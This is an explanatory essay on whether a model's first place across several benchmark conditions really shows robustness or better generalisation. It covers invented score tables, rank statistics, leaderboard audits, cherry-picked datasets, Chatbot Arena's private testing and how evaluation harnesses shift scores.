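# When ranking first across several evaluation conditions shows that a model is robust or generalises better

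## The claim and the assumptions behind it

Developers of machine-learning models compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and rank them by score. A model may do well on a single benchmark because of something peculiar to that test, such as the way its questions are phrased. Many researchers therefore repeat the test in altered forms, or run other tests, and report the ranking each time. When one model always ranks first, the write-up often includes a sentence like "Our model ranks first in all settings, which shows its robustness and superior generalisation." Robustness here loosely means that performance stays good when conditions change. Generalisation means that performance is also good on cases that were in neither the training data nor the tests.

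The part of that sentence before the comma reports scores, and the rest is an inference from them. This inference appears in both careful and careless work.

*AIFIND* (2026) trained a detector of manipulated faces, also called AIFIND, on four collections of real and faked images, one after another, and then tested it on four collections it had never seen. Detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AIFIND scored 0.93, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.88 on the new collections, and the best of three rival methods scored 0.88, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.81. Every method used the same underlying network, so a larger network could not explain the difference. The paper concluded that AIFIND showed "superior cross-dataset generalization across all unseen benchmarks". It also tested the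 detectors on images distorted in six ways at five strengths each, found AIFIND ahead at every strength, and took this as a sign that AIFIND would perform reliably in practice.

Companies reason in the same way in their announcements, sometimes from much smaller margins. In February 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called M2.5 and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which the model repairs reported faults in real software. To do this, a model needs a harness, which is software that presents the test to it, manages its context and tools, and collects its answers. MiniMax ran the benchmark in two harnesses, Droid and OpenCode, to examine how well M2.5 generalises. In Droid, M2.5 solved 79.7 per cent of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 78.9 per cent. In OpenCode, the scores were 76.1 and 75.9 per cent. MiniMax did not claim that M2.5 led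 on every benchmark, and M2.5's model card includes a mathematics contest on which it scored 86.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 98.0.

This wording is common. *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026) reports the highest accuracy at every level of compression and blurring, and describes this as "strong resistance" to both. Sometimes the claim rests on the highest average rather than on first place in every condition. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) claims the "highest average robustness" for its language model, which averaged 29.00 per cent over clean and altered versions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. The nearest rival averaged 28.87 per cent, and a rival was slightly ahead on three of the five alterations. Similar language is also used for models that don't rank first. MiniMax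 had already praised the "exceptional framework generalization" of M2.5's predecessor, M2.1, which solved 74.0 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9 per cent.

### Conditions and variants

An evaluation condition is the particular combination of questions, wording, format, input quality, scoring and software set-up used to run a test. Changing any of these creates a new condition. The original test is the unaltered benchmark, and a variant is a changed version of it.

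Many variants change how a question is presented but not what it asks, most simply by rewording it. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write five paraphrases of nearly every question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models on the almost 265,000 paraphrases. They kept the answer options in their original order so that any change in score would come from the wording. They ran the study because people phrase the same request in different ways, while a benchmark words each question only one way.

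Reordering the answer options addresses a different concern, that a model may favour a particular position in the list. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that its prepared version of one test had the correct answer in position A for all 500 questions, so a program that always picked the first option would have scored 100 per cent.

Some evaluation conditions use typing errors to imitate hasty users. *Brittlebench* (2026) includes misspellings, split words, merged words and stray spaces. Image models are tested in a similar way on corrupted images. *COD10K-C* (2026) takes the photographs from a test of finding camouflaged objects and applies eight kinds of corruption, including blur and noise, at five levels of severity, which makes 40 conditions from one set of photographs.

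Other variants use new material. Evaluators can write new questions by the same method as the old ones, which guards against a model having seen the originals in training. For arithmetic, an easier option is to keep the problem and change the numbers, as in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026). A bigger change is to use another dataset with its own sources and quirks, like the four unseen collections in *AIFIND*. The questions can also stay the same while the harness changes, as when MiniMax ran SWE-bench Verified in Droid and OpenCode.

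Researchers often classify such conditions as in-distribution, where the data come from the same source as the training data or the original test, or out-of-distribution, where they come from a different source. In one experiment, *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) trained a detector of AI-generated images on the output of two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and VQDM. The detector's average precision, for which 100 is perfect, was 100 on new images from those two generators (in-distribution) and 82.85 on face-swapped "deepfake" images (out-of-distribution).

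Readers can check whether a harness is out-of-distribution only if they know what the model was trained on. MiniMax called Droid and OpenCode out-of-distribution harnesses, but its announcement does not list the harnesses it used in training, so readers have to trust the description.

### An invented set of scores

In a made-up example, three models, A, B and C, each answer 1,000 questions on an original test. They then answer three altered versions of the same questions, one reworded, one with the answer options reordered and one with typing errors added. In the fifth condition, they answer 1,000 new questions on the same subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

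| Evaluation condition | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 92 | 80 | 78 |
| Reworded | 84 | 77 | 70 |
| Options reordered | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| Typing errors | 76 | 73 | 64 |
| Newly written questions | 72 | 70 | 60 |

A model's rank is its place in the order of scores within one condition. Model A has rank 1 in all five rows, so the first half of the typical sentence would be true of it.

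A model's lead is the gap between its score and the next-highest score in the same row of the table. On the reworded questions, A leads by 7 percentage points, 84 against 77. A model's drop is the fall in its score from the original test to a variant, found by reading down its column. A's drop on the reworded questions is 8 points, from 92 to 84.

With three models anyone can see whether two conditions put them in the same order. With thirty it takes a number, and a usual one is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models and ask whether the two conditions agree about which member of the pair is better. Tau is the number of pairs on which they agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of pairs:

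tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Models A, B and C form three pairs, and each pair is in the same order in every row of the table, so tau between any two rows is 3/3 = 1. If B and C had swapped places on the reworded questions, tau between that row and the original would have been (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Tau depends only on the order, so a lead of 12 points counts the same as a lead of 2 points. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used tau to compare the order of language models on three benchmarks before and after changing the vocabulary or sentence structure of the questions.

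### From first places to robustness

A run of first places is persuasive because it seems to show more than a better average score. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined the phrase "state of the art", which often appears in more than 30 per cent of abstracts at major AI conferences, and listed what readers may take it to mean: a better average score, an improvement large enough to matter, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that holds under small changes. Oh objects that researchers normally check only the average. Model A's developers went further by changing the test four times. Their model ranked first each time, which looks like direct evidence of consistent wins and a stable ranking.

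Still, five first places are facts about five lists, and "robust" and "generalises better" are claims about something else. To get from the lists to the claims, one has to assume four things:

1. The first places are real and fairly obtained.
2. The conditions count as separate evidence.
3. Staying first means losing little.
4. The tested conditions represent those the claim is about.

The first places are real if the order would not change with another draw of 1,000 questions of the same kind. They are fairly obtained if A's developers gave B and C the same harness, allowances and setup effort as A, and if A had not seen the test questions in its training data (a fault known as contamination). AIFIND ran its rivals' methods on the same network as its own to make the comparison fairer.

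The assumption about separate evidence concerns how much the later first places add to the earlier ones. Five wins are much more convincing than one if the result of each attempt doesn't depend on the others. But in the invented case, four of the five conditions use the same 1,000 questions, and in *COD10K-C* all 40 conditions use the same photographs. A reader who is impressed by the number 40 has assumed, probably without noticing, that those conditions amount to many separate tests.

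Inferring robustness from a first-place rank assumes that a model that stays first loses little performance when conditions change. But a rank compares A with B and C under one condition, while robustness concerns how A's performance differs between conditions. Papers typically move from the first comparison to the second without stating the assumption. Some report the second comparison directly. *COD10K-C* bases its robustness claim partly on the share of clean performance that a model keeps under corruption, which was 92.3 per cent for the best of the four models. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports changes on altered and unaltered images separately. Its training method raised average accuracy on geometrically transformed images by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.30 points.

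Applying the result to untested conditions requires assuming that the tested ones are representative. Readers mainly want to know how a model will perform in harnesses other than Droid and OpenCode, or on the faked faces that will circulate next year rather than those in the four collections tested. The results support such claims only if the tested conditions resemble the untested ones in whatever respects affect the scores.

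The two halves of the conclusion depend on different assumptions from this list, though both require the first places to be real. Calling a model "robust" also requires that it lose little in new conditions. Saying that it "generalises better than its rivals" does not, at least in principle, because a model could lose a great deal in every new condition and still finish ahead of the others. That claim does require the tested conditions to be representative.

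### What hangs on the claim

People use these sentences to choose a model, and the choice can involve a lot of money. MiniMax put the total cost of a SWE-bench Verified task with M2.5 at a tenth of the cost with Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose a firm runs Opus 4.6 in its own harness rather than in Droid or OpenCode. If the two models are nearly tied in that harness too, the firm can save most of its bill by switching. But if M2.5 does worse there, more repairs will fail. Many such decisions draw on leaderboard rankings, which can change. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* cites earlier work in which merely reordering the answer options of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, shifted models by up to eight places.

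A firm that has chosen the best available model must still decide how much to rely on it. Suppose a help desk adopts Model A and its customers type in a hurry. A manager who takes "robust" to mean that accuracy will stay near 92 per cent will expect about 80 wrong answers in every thousand and hire only enough people to catch that many. At A's score for typing errors there would be 240, so the help desk would be short of staff even though A was still the best of the three models.

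*Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which concerns small language models for industrial work, reports a much starker case. Further training on technical reports raised one model's score on a benchmark of industrial questions from 34.0 to 49.6 per cent, while a rival called RAG-Instruct scored 28.0. On rephrased versions of the questions, RAG-Instruct scored 33.0 per cent and the newly trained model scored zero. An operator who chose by the original test would have picked the model that got every rephrased question wrong. The paper attributes the zero to a deep brittleness in the underlying model, which had also scored zero before the extra training. That may be right, but a score of exactly zero that stayed the same through two different rounds of training is strange enough that it would be worth first ruling out a fault in the scoring or the answer format.

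## What "ranks first" depends on

A model that "ranks first across settings" may have the highest average over all the conditions, win most of them, or win every one. Model A in the invented table does all three. Its average over the five conditions is 81.2 per cent, against 75.4 for B and 68.2 for C, and it leads every row. But a model can easily have the highest average without winning most conditions. Suppose A kept its 92 on the original test and finished one point behind B in each of the other four conditions. A's average would be 77.0, still the highest of the three, although B had beaten it in four of the five conditions.

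*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the scores of eleven models on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with very long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not rank first on any of the five tasks that the paper lists separately.

### What each kind of first place supports

The model with the highest average across the tested conditions will give the most correct answers to someone whose work contains those conditions in the same proportions. If the proportions differ, another model may do better.

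Winning most of the tested conditions supports a claim about how often the model ranks first in them. This doesn't account for the size of the wins and losses, so the model could lose the remaining conditions badly enough to have a poor average.

Ranking first in every condition supports a stronger conclusion. If model A is ahead in every condition, it has the highest weighted average whatever the weights, because it is ahead in every term of the sum. Dropping some conditions or counting some twice therefore cannot change its first place.

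### An audit of average winners

Oh, who objects to claims that rest on an average alone, measured how often the winner on average also has the other properties that readers expect. He took ten public leaderboards as they stood at the end of 2025 and compared the top 20 models on each in pairs, which makes 190 pairs. (Two of the leaderboards had only 14 usable models, or 91 pairs.) In every pair, the model with the better average counts as the winner. Oh then looked at the winner's lead on each separate dataset or task and applied three checks:

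effect size = average lead / standard deviation of the leads

win rate = datasets on which the winner is ahead / all datasets

breakdown point = fewest datasets whose removal erases the winner's average lead / all datasets

A pair fails if its effect size is 0.2 or less, its win rate is 0.6 or less, or its breakdown point is 0.2 or less. The altered version of Model A passes the first check against B but fails the other two. Its leads over B are 12, −1, −1, −1 and −1 points, which average 1.6 with a standard deviation of 5.8, so the effect size is 0.28. It wins one test in five, so the win rate is 0.2. Removing the original test is enough to put B ahead, so the breakdown point is also 0.2.

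The table gives the percentage of pairs that failed each check on the ten leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Datasets or tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (general knowledge) | 57 | 23.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 39.5 |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 21.6 | 39.5 | 35.8 | 44.2 |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 45.8 |
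| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 40.5 | 42.1 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 21.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 | 53.7 |
| TabArena, two classes (tables of data) | 30 | 27.9 | 37.9 | 58.9 | 61.1 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 51.6 | 58.9 |
| TabArena, numerical prediction | 13 | 3.2 | 46.8 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 57.1 | 61.5 |
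| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 54.9 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 74.7 |

Of all 1,702 pairs, 52 per cent failed at least one check. Only seven of the ten leaderboards are distinct, since TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice. The two TSFM-Bench rows cover the same models and datasets and differ only in how they measure error, so comparing them shows the effect of that choice. The share of failing pairs rises from 61.5 to 74.7 per cent when errors are squared, which lets a single badly predicted dataset dominate the average.

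Failures were also more common near the top. On HELM MMLU, 53.3 per cent of pairs among the best 10 models failed a check, compared with 20.5 per cent among the best 60. A claim that a model ranks first depends on comparisons among the top models, which are the hardest to separate.

Oh grants that averages help people find good models but denies that they justify a claim of general superiority. In his example, a tutoring service picks a model by its average on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and then discovers that the model is weak at chemistry. That is a fair point, but someone choosing a model for questions that resemble the whole mixture loses nothing by going by the average, and has no reason to choose differently because a pair failed a check.

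The cut-offs look arbitrary too. Oh replies that they are lenient by the standards of the statistical literature, where one proposal sets the bar for calling a method better at a 75 per cent chance that it beats the other. He adds that the result survives looser cut-offs, but he overstates this. He writes that the share of failing pairs stays above half on all ten leaderboards when any one cut-off is at its loosest, yet the table shows four leaderboards below half at the ordinary settings. With the win-rate cut-off lowered to 0.5, between 35.3 and 74.7 per cent of pairs fail, depending on the leaderboard, which is still a large share.

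Failures on the three checks overlap heavily. On HELM MMLU, a pair that fails at least one check fails 2.3 on average, so the total is not much higher than the figure for the strictest check alone. This overlap weakens Oh's claim that the checks pick up distinct faults.

Oh's experiment with MMLU shows that adding subjects won't turn an inconsistent winner into a consistent one. With sets of 7 subjects, 30.0 per cent of pairs failed at least one check, and with all 57 the figure was 39.5 per cent. He concludes that tasks within a benchmark are too similar for extra ones to add much evidence. A simpler explanation would hold even for unrelated tasks. If a model beats its rival on 55 per cent of all conceivable subjects, testing it on more of them will measure that win rate more precisely but won't raise it. The same goes for the effect size. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the extra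 subjects were uninformative.

Oh concedes that a check can fail either because the evidence for the winner is weak or because the benchmark combines tasks that favour different kinds of model. In TabArena, for instance, older tree-based methods dominate some types of dataset and neural networks dominate others. With such a mix, a model can reliably have the best average score and still reliably be the worse choice on most datasets. The claim that it has the highest average then still holds, but the claim that it is better across the board fails under either explanation.

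None of this changes the result when one model wins under every condition. Its win rate is 1, and removing datasets cannot reverse the ranking. With fewer than 25 conditions, its effect size must also exceed 0.2, however small its leads. The effect size compares a lead with how much it varies between conditions, so a lead that is tiny everywhere can still produce a large value. MiniMax's M2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.8 points in one harness and 0.2 in the other, which gives an effect size of about 1.2. By the convention Oh uses, 0.8 or more is large.

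A model that ranks first in every condition passes all three checks almost automatically. Such small leads may still be due to chance. The result also depends on which rivals took part, which conditions the developers reported, which version of the model they entered, and how they set everything up, all of which a reader of the score table has to take as given.

### The rivals

Ranking first in every condition shows only that a model beat the models it was compared with. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, had consistently outperformed other methods on forecasting benchmarks. Then a 2022 study tested a single-layer linear model, about the simplest competitor possible, and it beat them on several datasets. The Transformers had ranked first because earlier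 comparisons left out the linear model, which looked too weak to include.

Weak rivals can also affect the order of two stronger models when researchers average ranks instead of scores. Researchers often average ranks when the conditions use different scales, since it makes little sense to average a word error rate with an accuracy. Suppose A and B are more evenly matched than in the invented table, and A beats B in three of five conditions and loses in the other two. A's ranks are then 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, a mean of 1.4, and B's mean rank is 1.6, so A is ahead.

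We now add Model D to the comparison. It ranks below both A and B in the three conditions that A wins, and between them in the two that B wins.

| Model | 1st condition | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

B is now ahead, although neither model's answers have changed and A still beats B in three of the five conditions. The order changed because D ranks above A in the two conditions that A had already lost, which moves A down one place in each.

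The result of a mean-rank test on two algorithms can also depend on which other algorithms are in the pool, as Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* In one of their constructed cases, two algorithms each win ten of twenty datasets by the same margin, so a direct comparison finds no difference. When three other algorithms join the pool, the mean-rank test finds a significant difference between the original two. They also compared naive Bayes with a refinement of it on 54 real datasets, adding two of five other classifiers to the pool in each of the ten possible ways. The test found a significant difference between naive Bayes and its refinement in seven of the ten pools.

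Researchers can cause this unintentionally. A paper that introduces a new method usually also tests cut-down versions of it to show which parts matter. Suppose a rival beats the new method in three conditions out of five, and the paper includes three weaker versions of the new method that always rank directly behind the full one. The new method ranks second in the three conditions it loses, but the rival ranks fifth in the two it loses, because the weaker versions also finish ahead of it. The new method's mean rank is 1.6 and the rival's is 2.6, although the rival won more often.

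Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared. One such test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gave the same result for their two classifiers in every pool. Averages of raw scores do not have this fault either. A model that ranks first in every condition also stays first overall, however many weaker models are added.

### The choice of conditions

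Dehghani and colleagues use the term "benchmark lottery" for the idea that a method's reputation depends partly on which tests its field happened to adopt. The models they studied are long out of date, but their demonstration doesn't depend on them. They took about 55 language models' scores on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and averaged each model's scores over every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners. On a set of 19 image tasks, the order of 32 models on a single task agreed only moderately with their overall order. Kendall's tau averaged about 0.60 and was negative for some tasks.

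Roque and colleagues asked how many models someone could present as the winner by choosing the datasets. They ranked 13 forecasting methods on a collection of standard datasets and searched for favourable subsets. With four datasets, a typical number for papers in that field, they could make six of the 13 methods (46 per cent) look like the best and could put 77 per cent in the top three. One selection of six datasets put a method called TCN first, although its rank on individual datasets varied from 1 to 13. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" for both accidental and deliberate selection, which is sensible because the effect on the reader is the same.

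In these cases, the winner is chosen on the combined score. A developer can also produce a clean sweep by dropping conditions, although nobody can undo one that way. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) does this on purpose, with a method that discards the first quarter of each time series and measures the distance between what remains. The idea is silly, as results on the whole archive confirm, but the method beats the baseline on all twenty datasets in a hand-picked subset.

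When the UCR archive held 85 datasets, a method that beat its rival on only a quarter of them would still have had 21 wins to choose from. *The UCR Time Series Archive* points out that when researchers report on part of the archive, an outsider has almost no way to tell whether they chose that part before or after seeing the results. Similarly, a developer could run fifteen variants and publish only the four that Model A won, and the resulting table would look exactly like the invented table.

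Some first places do hold up under this kind of check. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) studied models that turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. They re-ranked the models using 15 ways of combining scores, and also using several selections of datasets. For matching sentences with their translations, the model bge-m3 kept its place through every change in all five languages they examined closely. But across all types of task, only a small group of models stayed strong throughout. Researchers can run this kind of check on scores they already have.

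### The choice of version

Developers usually have several candidate models and must decide which to release. If they decide by testing the candidates on the leaderboard itself, the winner's score will overstate how well it performs.

The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let companies test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

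This helps because each version's measured rating is its true strength plus some luck in the votes. A developer who picks the highest of many ratings tends to pick a version that is both good and lucky, so its expected rating is higher than that of a version entered alone. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. They give it as about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in their main text. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the best of 10 should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The first figure then implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't describe the same simulation.

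Their experiment on the live site is more persuasive. They entered two identical copies of one model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap. By its own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive after release. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena also planned to mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes. The software developer Simon Willison complained that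 an earlier, shorter reply had ignored the main point, that companies could hide the scores of the versions they didn't choose.

Both sides have an interest here, since several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product. Arena has the better argument about the part of the gain that comes from luck. Fresh votes do average out the luck, and the overlapping ranges are what one would expect of identical copies. (A company also exploits this kind of luck when it enters several copies.) But fresh votes won't remove the part that comes from real differences between versions. Arena regards that part as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model.

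A version that a company chose because it pleased Arena's voters benefits people who want what those voters want. It may have no advantage for other people or uses, which a claim to generalise must cover. Singh and colleagues trained models on data from Arena and more than doubled their win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a language model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human voters.

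Most tests don't collect new votes. A fixed benchmark uses the same questions every time, so a version that scored well on them by luck will score well again. If A's developers trained ten versions and reported the one that happened to win all five conditions, rerunning the same five tests would not reveal the selection, but testing on new questions might.

### Settings and harnesses

Even when the rivals, conditions and versions are settled, which model ranks first can also depend on how the tests are run. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a score as the output of a chain of stages: the dataset, the prompt, how the model is run, how its answers are extracted and marked, and how the marks are combined. The score therefore depends on all of these as well as on the model.

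A ranking can be wrong when a stage of the evaluation treats the models differently. On the newly written questions in the invented table, A leads B by 72 to 70. Suppose the marking program accepts only a bare letter, and B sometimes answers in a full sentence. If the program therefore rejects three of B's correct answers in every hundred questions, B should have scored 73, and A no longer ranks first in every condition.

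Tuning works in the same way. Developers know their own model well and will try many prompts or training settings for it, while rivals often run on their default settings. Roque and colleagues list inconsistent and unfair tuning among the common faults of forecasting studies, and they cite earlier work that traced exaggerated gains in another field to comparisons between networks of different designs. Oh reports that TabArena found a model reaches its full potential on the benchmark's data only when it is trained under many settings and the results are combined. A rival on default settings could therefore lose in every condition because of a single decision made before the first test.

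The harness can matter more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

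The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also identifies a misleading comparison that had spread widely, including through its own coverage. Reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Astra ranks first either way, but its lead is 55 points instead of 92 when both models are scored in the Standard harness.

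OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled the model's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's. The company has an interest in the higher score, but its complaint is reasonable. A harness that discards earlier reasoning does more harm to a model that relies on it, so testing every model in the same harness doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

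There are two defensible ways to compare models here. One is to give them all the same harness and accept that it will suit some better than others. The other is to give each model the harness in which it works best, which is closer to what a customer would do, provided that every developer puts in similar effort. Comparing one model in its best harness with another in the standard harness does neither, and it can change which model ranks first. Strands Agents, which publishes software for building AI agents, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the Strands harness, against an official score of 30.16 per cent. The company was measuring its own product, so somebody independent ought to repeat the test. If the result is confirmed, Opus 5 is far behind Astra when both use the Standard harness, far ahead when only Opus 5 has a specialised one, and level with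 Astra when both do.

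## What robustness means and why a rank does not measure it

Suppose the earlier checks have confirmed that Model A really was the best of the three in all five conditions. Whether A is robust still depends on what "robust" means, and engineers seldom define it. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that "robustness" is missing from the indexes of three of the most influential machine learning textbooks. Researchers tend either to define it narrowly for one kind of problem or to leave it undefined.

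Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier. The target is what should stay stable, which is usually accuracy but can also be a model's individual answers or the explanations that accompany them. The modifier is what changes, such as the wording of the questions or the X-ray machine that produces a diagnostic model's images.

Hardly anything stays stable under every possible change, and few uses require perfect stability. A claim of robustness therefore also needs a domain, which is the set of changes it covers, and a tolerance, which is how far the target may move. In Freiesleben and Grote's example, a model that supports clinical decisions needs a much smaller tolerance than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Their formal definition amounts to this:

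for every change in the domain: distance between the target before and after the change ≤ tolerance

We can apply it to the invented scores. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the way a question is presented, and the domain contains rewording, reordering and typing errors. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, Model B is robust because it loses only 3, 3 and 7 points. Model A loses 8, 10 and 16 points and Model C loses 8, 9 and 14, so neither is robust. All three models would pass if we took typing errors out of the domain or raised the tolerance to 16 points.

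So "A is robust" can be true or false of the same scores, depending on choices that such claims usually leave out. A claim that names no target, modifier, domain or tolerance can't be tested, because no result would count against it. Reading it as "robust to everything" doesn't help, because, as Freiesleben and Grote note, there are always some conditions in which a model's performance falls.

Whether A meets the definition also depends only on A's own scores, not on its rank. In MiniMax's comparison of two harnesses, M2.5 ranked first in both, but its score differed by 3.6 points between them, while the score of the second-placed Claude Opus 4.6 differed by 3.0. The gap between 3.6 and 3.0 is too small to matter, but it shows that the top-ranked model need not be the one whose score changes least.

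Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a yes-or-no property, but researchers usually claim that one model is *more* robust than another. We can extend the definition to such claims by comparing the smallest tolerance each model would meet in a given domain, which is that model's largest drop. Over all four altered conditions, the largest drop is 20 points for A, 10 for B and 18 for C, so B is the most robust of the three and A the least.

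This standard is demanding because a model that does badly in one condition fails it, however rarely that condition occurs. Anyone who finds it too strict can leave the rare condition out of the domain, as long as they say so.

The word "interventions" also implies changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, as Lunardi and colleagues did with their paraphrases. But the newly written questions in the invented table may also be harder than the old ones, in which case part of each model's loss reflects the difficulty of the questions and not a weakness in the model.

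### Robustness and generalisation

A diagnostic model trained on one hospital's X-rays may do well on new patients at the same hospital. This is generalisation in its usual technical sense, meaning low error on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Robustness concerns whether the model stays accurate when its environment changes, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner. Freiesleben and Grote regard generalisation in this sense as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

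Many researchers also speak of generalising to data from a different source. This sounds much like robustness, but the two can give opposite results. On the newly written questions, A's higher score is evidence that it generalises better than B, but its score also dropped twice as much as B's, which is evidence that it is less robust. Freiesleben and Grote prefer to separate the terms for another reason, which is that "out-of-distribution generalisation" does not specify the new source or how large a loss is acceptable. This is a fair criticism of how people use the term, but it is a weaker reason to separate the two, because anyone could fix the problem by stating both.

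Evaluators usually assess robustness by a model's accuracy on altered data, which treats it as another form of generalisation. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) argues that this practice has no theoretical justification. Accuracy on altered data depends both on how good the model was to begin with and on how much the alteration affected it, and a single score cannot separate the two.

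Their alternative, posterior agreement, measures how far the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers overlap before and after a change. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 90 per cent on the original question and 55 per cent on a reworded one. It picks the same option both times, so its accuracy is unchanged, but posterior agreement can detect the drop in probability. The measure compares the model only with itself, so it needs no answer key, but it also cannot show whether the model's answers are correct. A perfect classifier and one that always gives the same answer would both count as robust.

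### Measures applied to the invented scores

Most evaluators have only accuracy scores, and they can judge robustness from them in several ways. In the table below, *a* is a model's accuracy on the original test and *v* is its accuracy on the newly written questions, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the variant | v | 72% | 70% | 60% |
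| Worst-condition accuracy | lowest score in any condition | 72% | 70% | 60% |
| Drop | a − v | 20 points | 10 points | 18 points |
| Proportional drop | (a − v) / a | 21.7% | 12.5% | 23.1% |
| Growth in error rate | (1 − v) / (1 − a) | 3.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Fall in log-odds | ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(v / (1 − v)) | 1.50 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

The odds in the last row are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Model A gives 92 right answers for every 8 wrong ones on the original test, or 11.5 to 1, and 72 for every 28 on the new questions, or about 2.6 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

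Model A does best on the top two measures, which record how high the score is. Model B does best on the other four, which record how much the score changed.

Accuracy on the variant can be a misleading measure of robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives a hypothetical example in which one model falls from 80 per cent on the original test to 75 on the variant, and another falls from 90 to 76. The second model ranks higher on the variant, although it lost 14 points and the other lost 5. The paper proposes a measure called effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on the variant with the accuracy expected from its original score.

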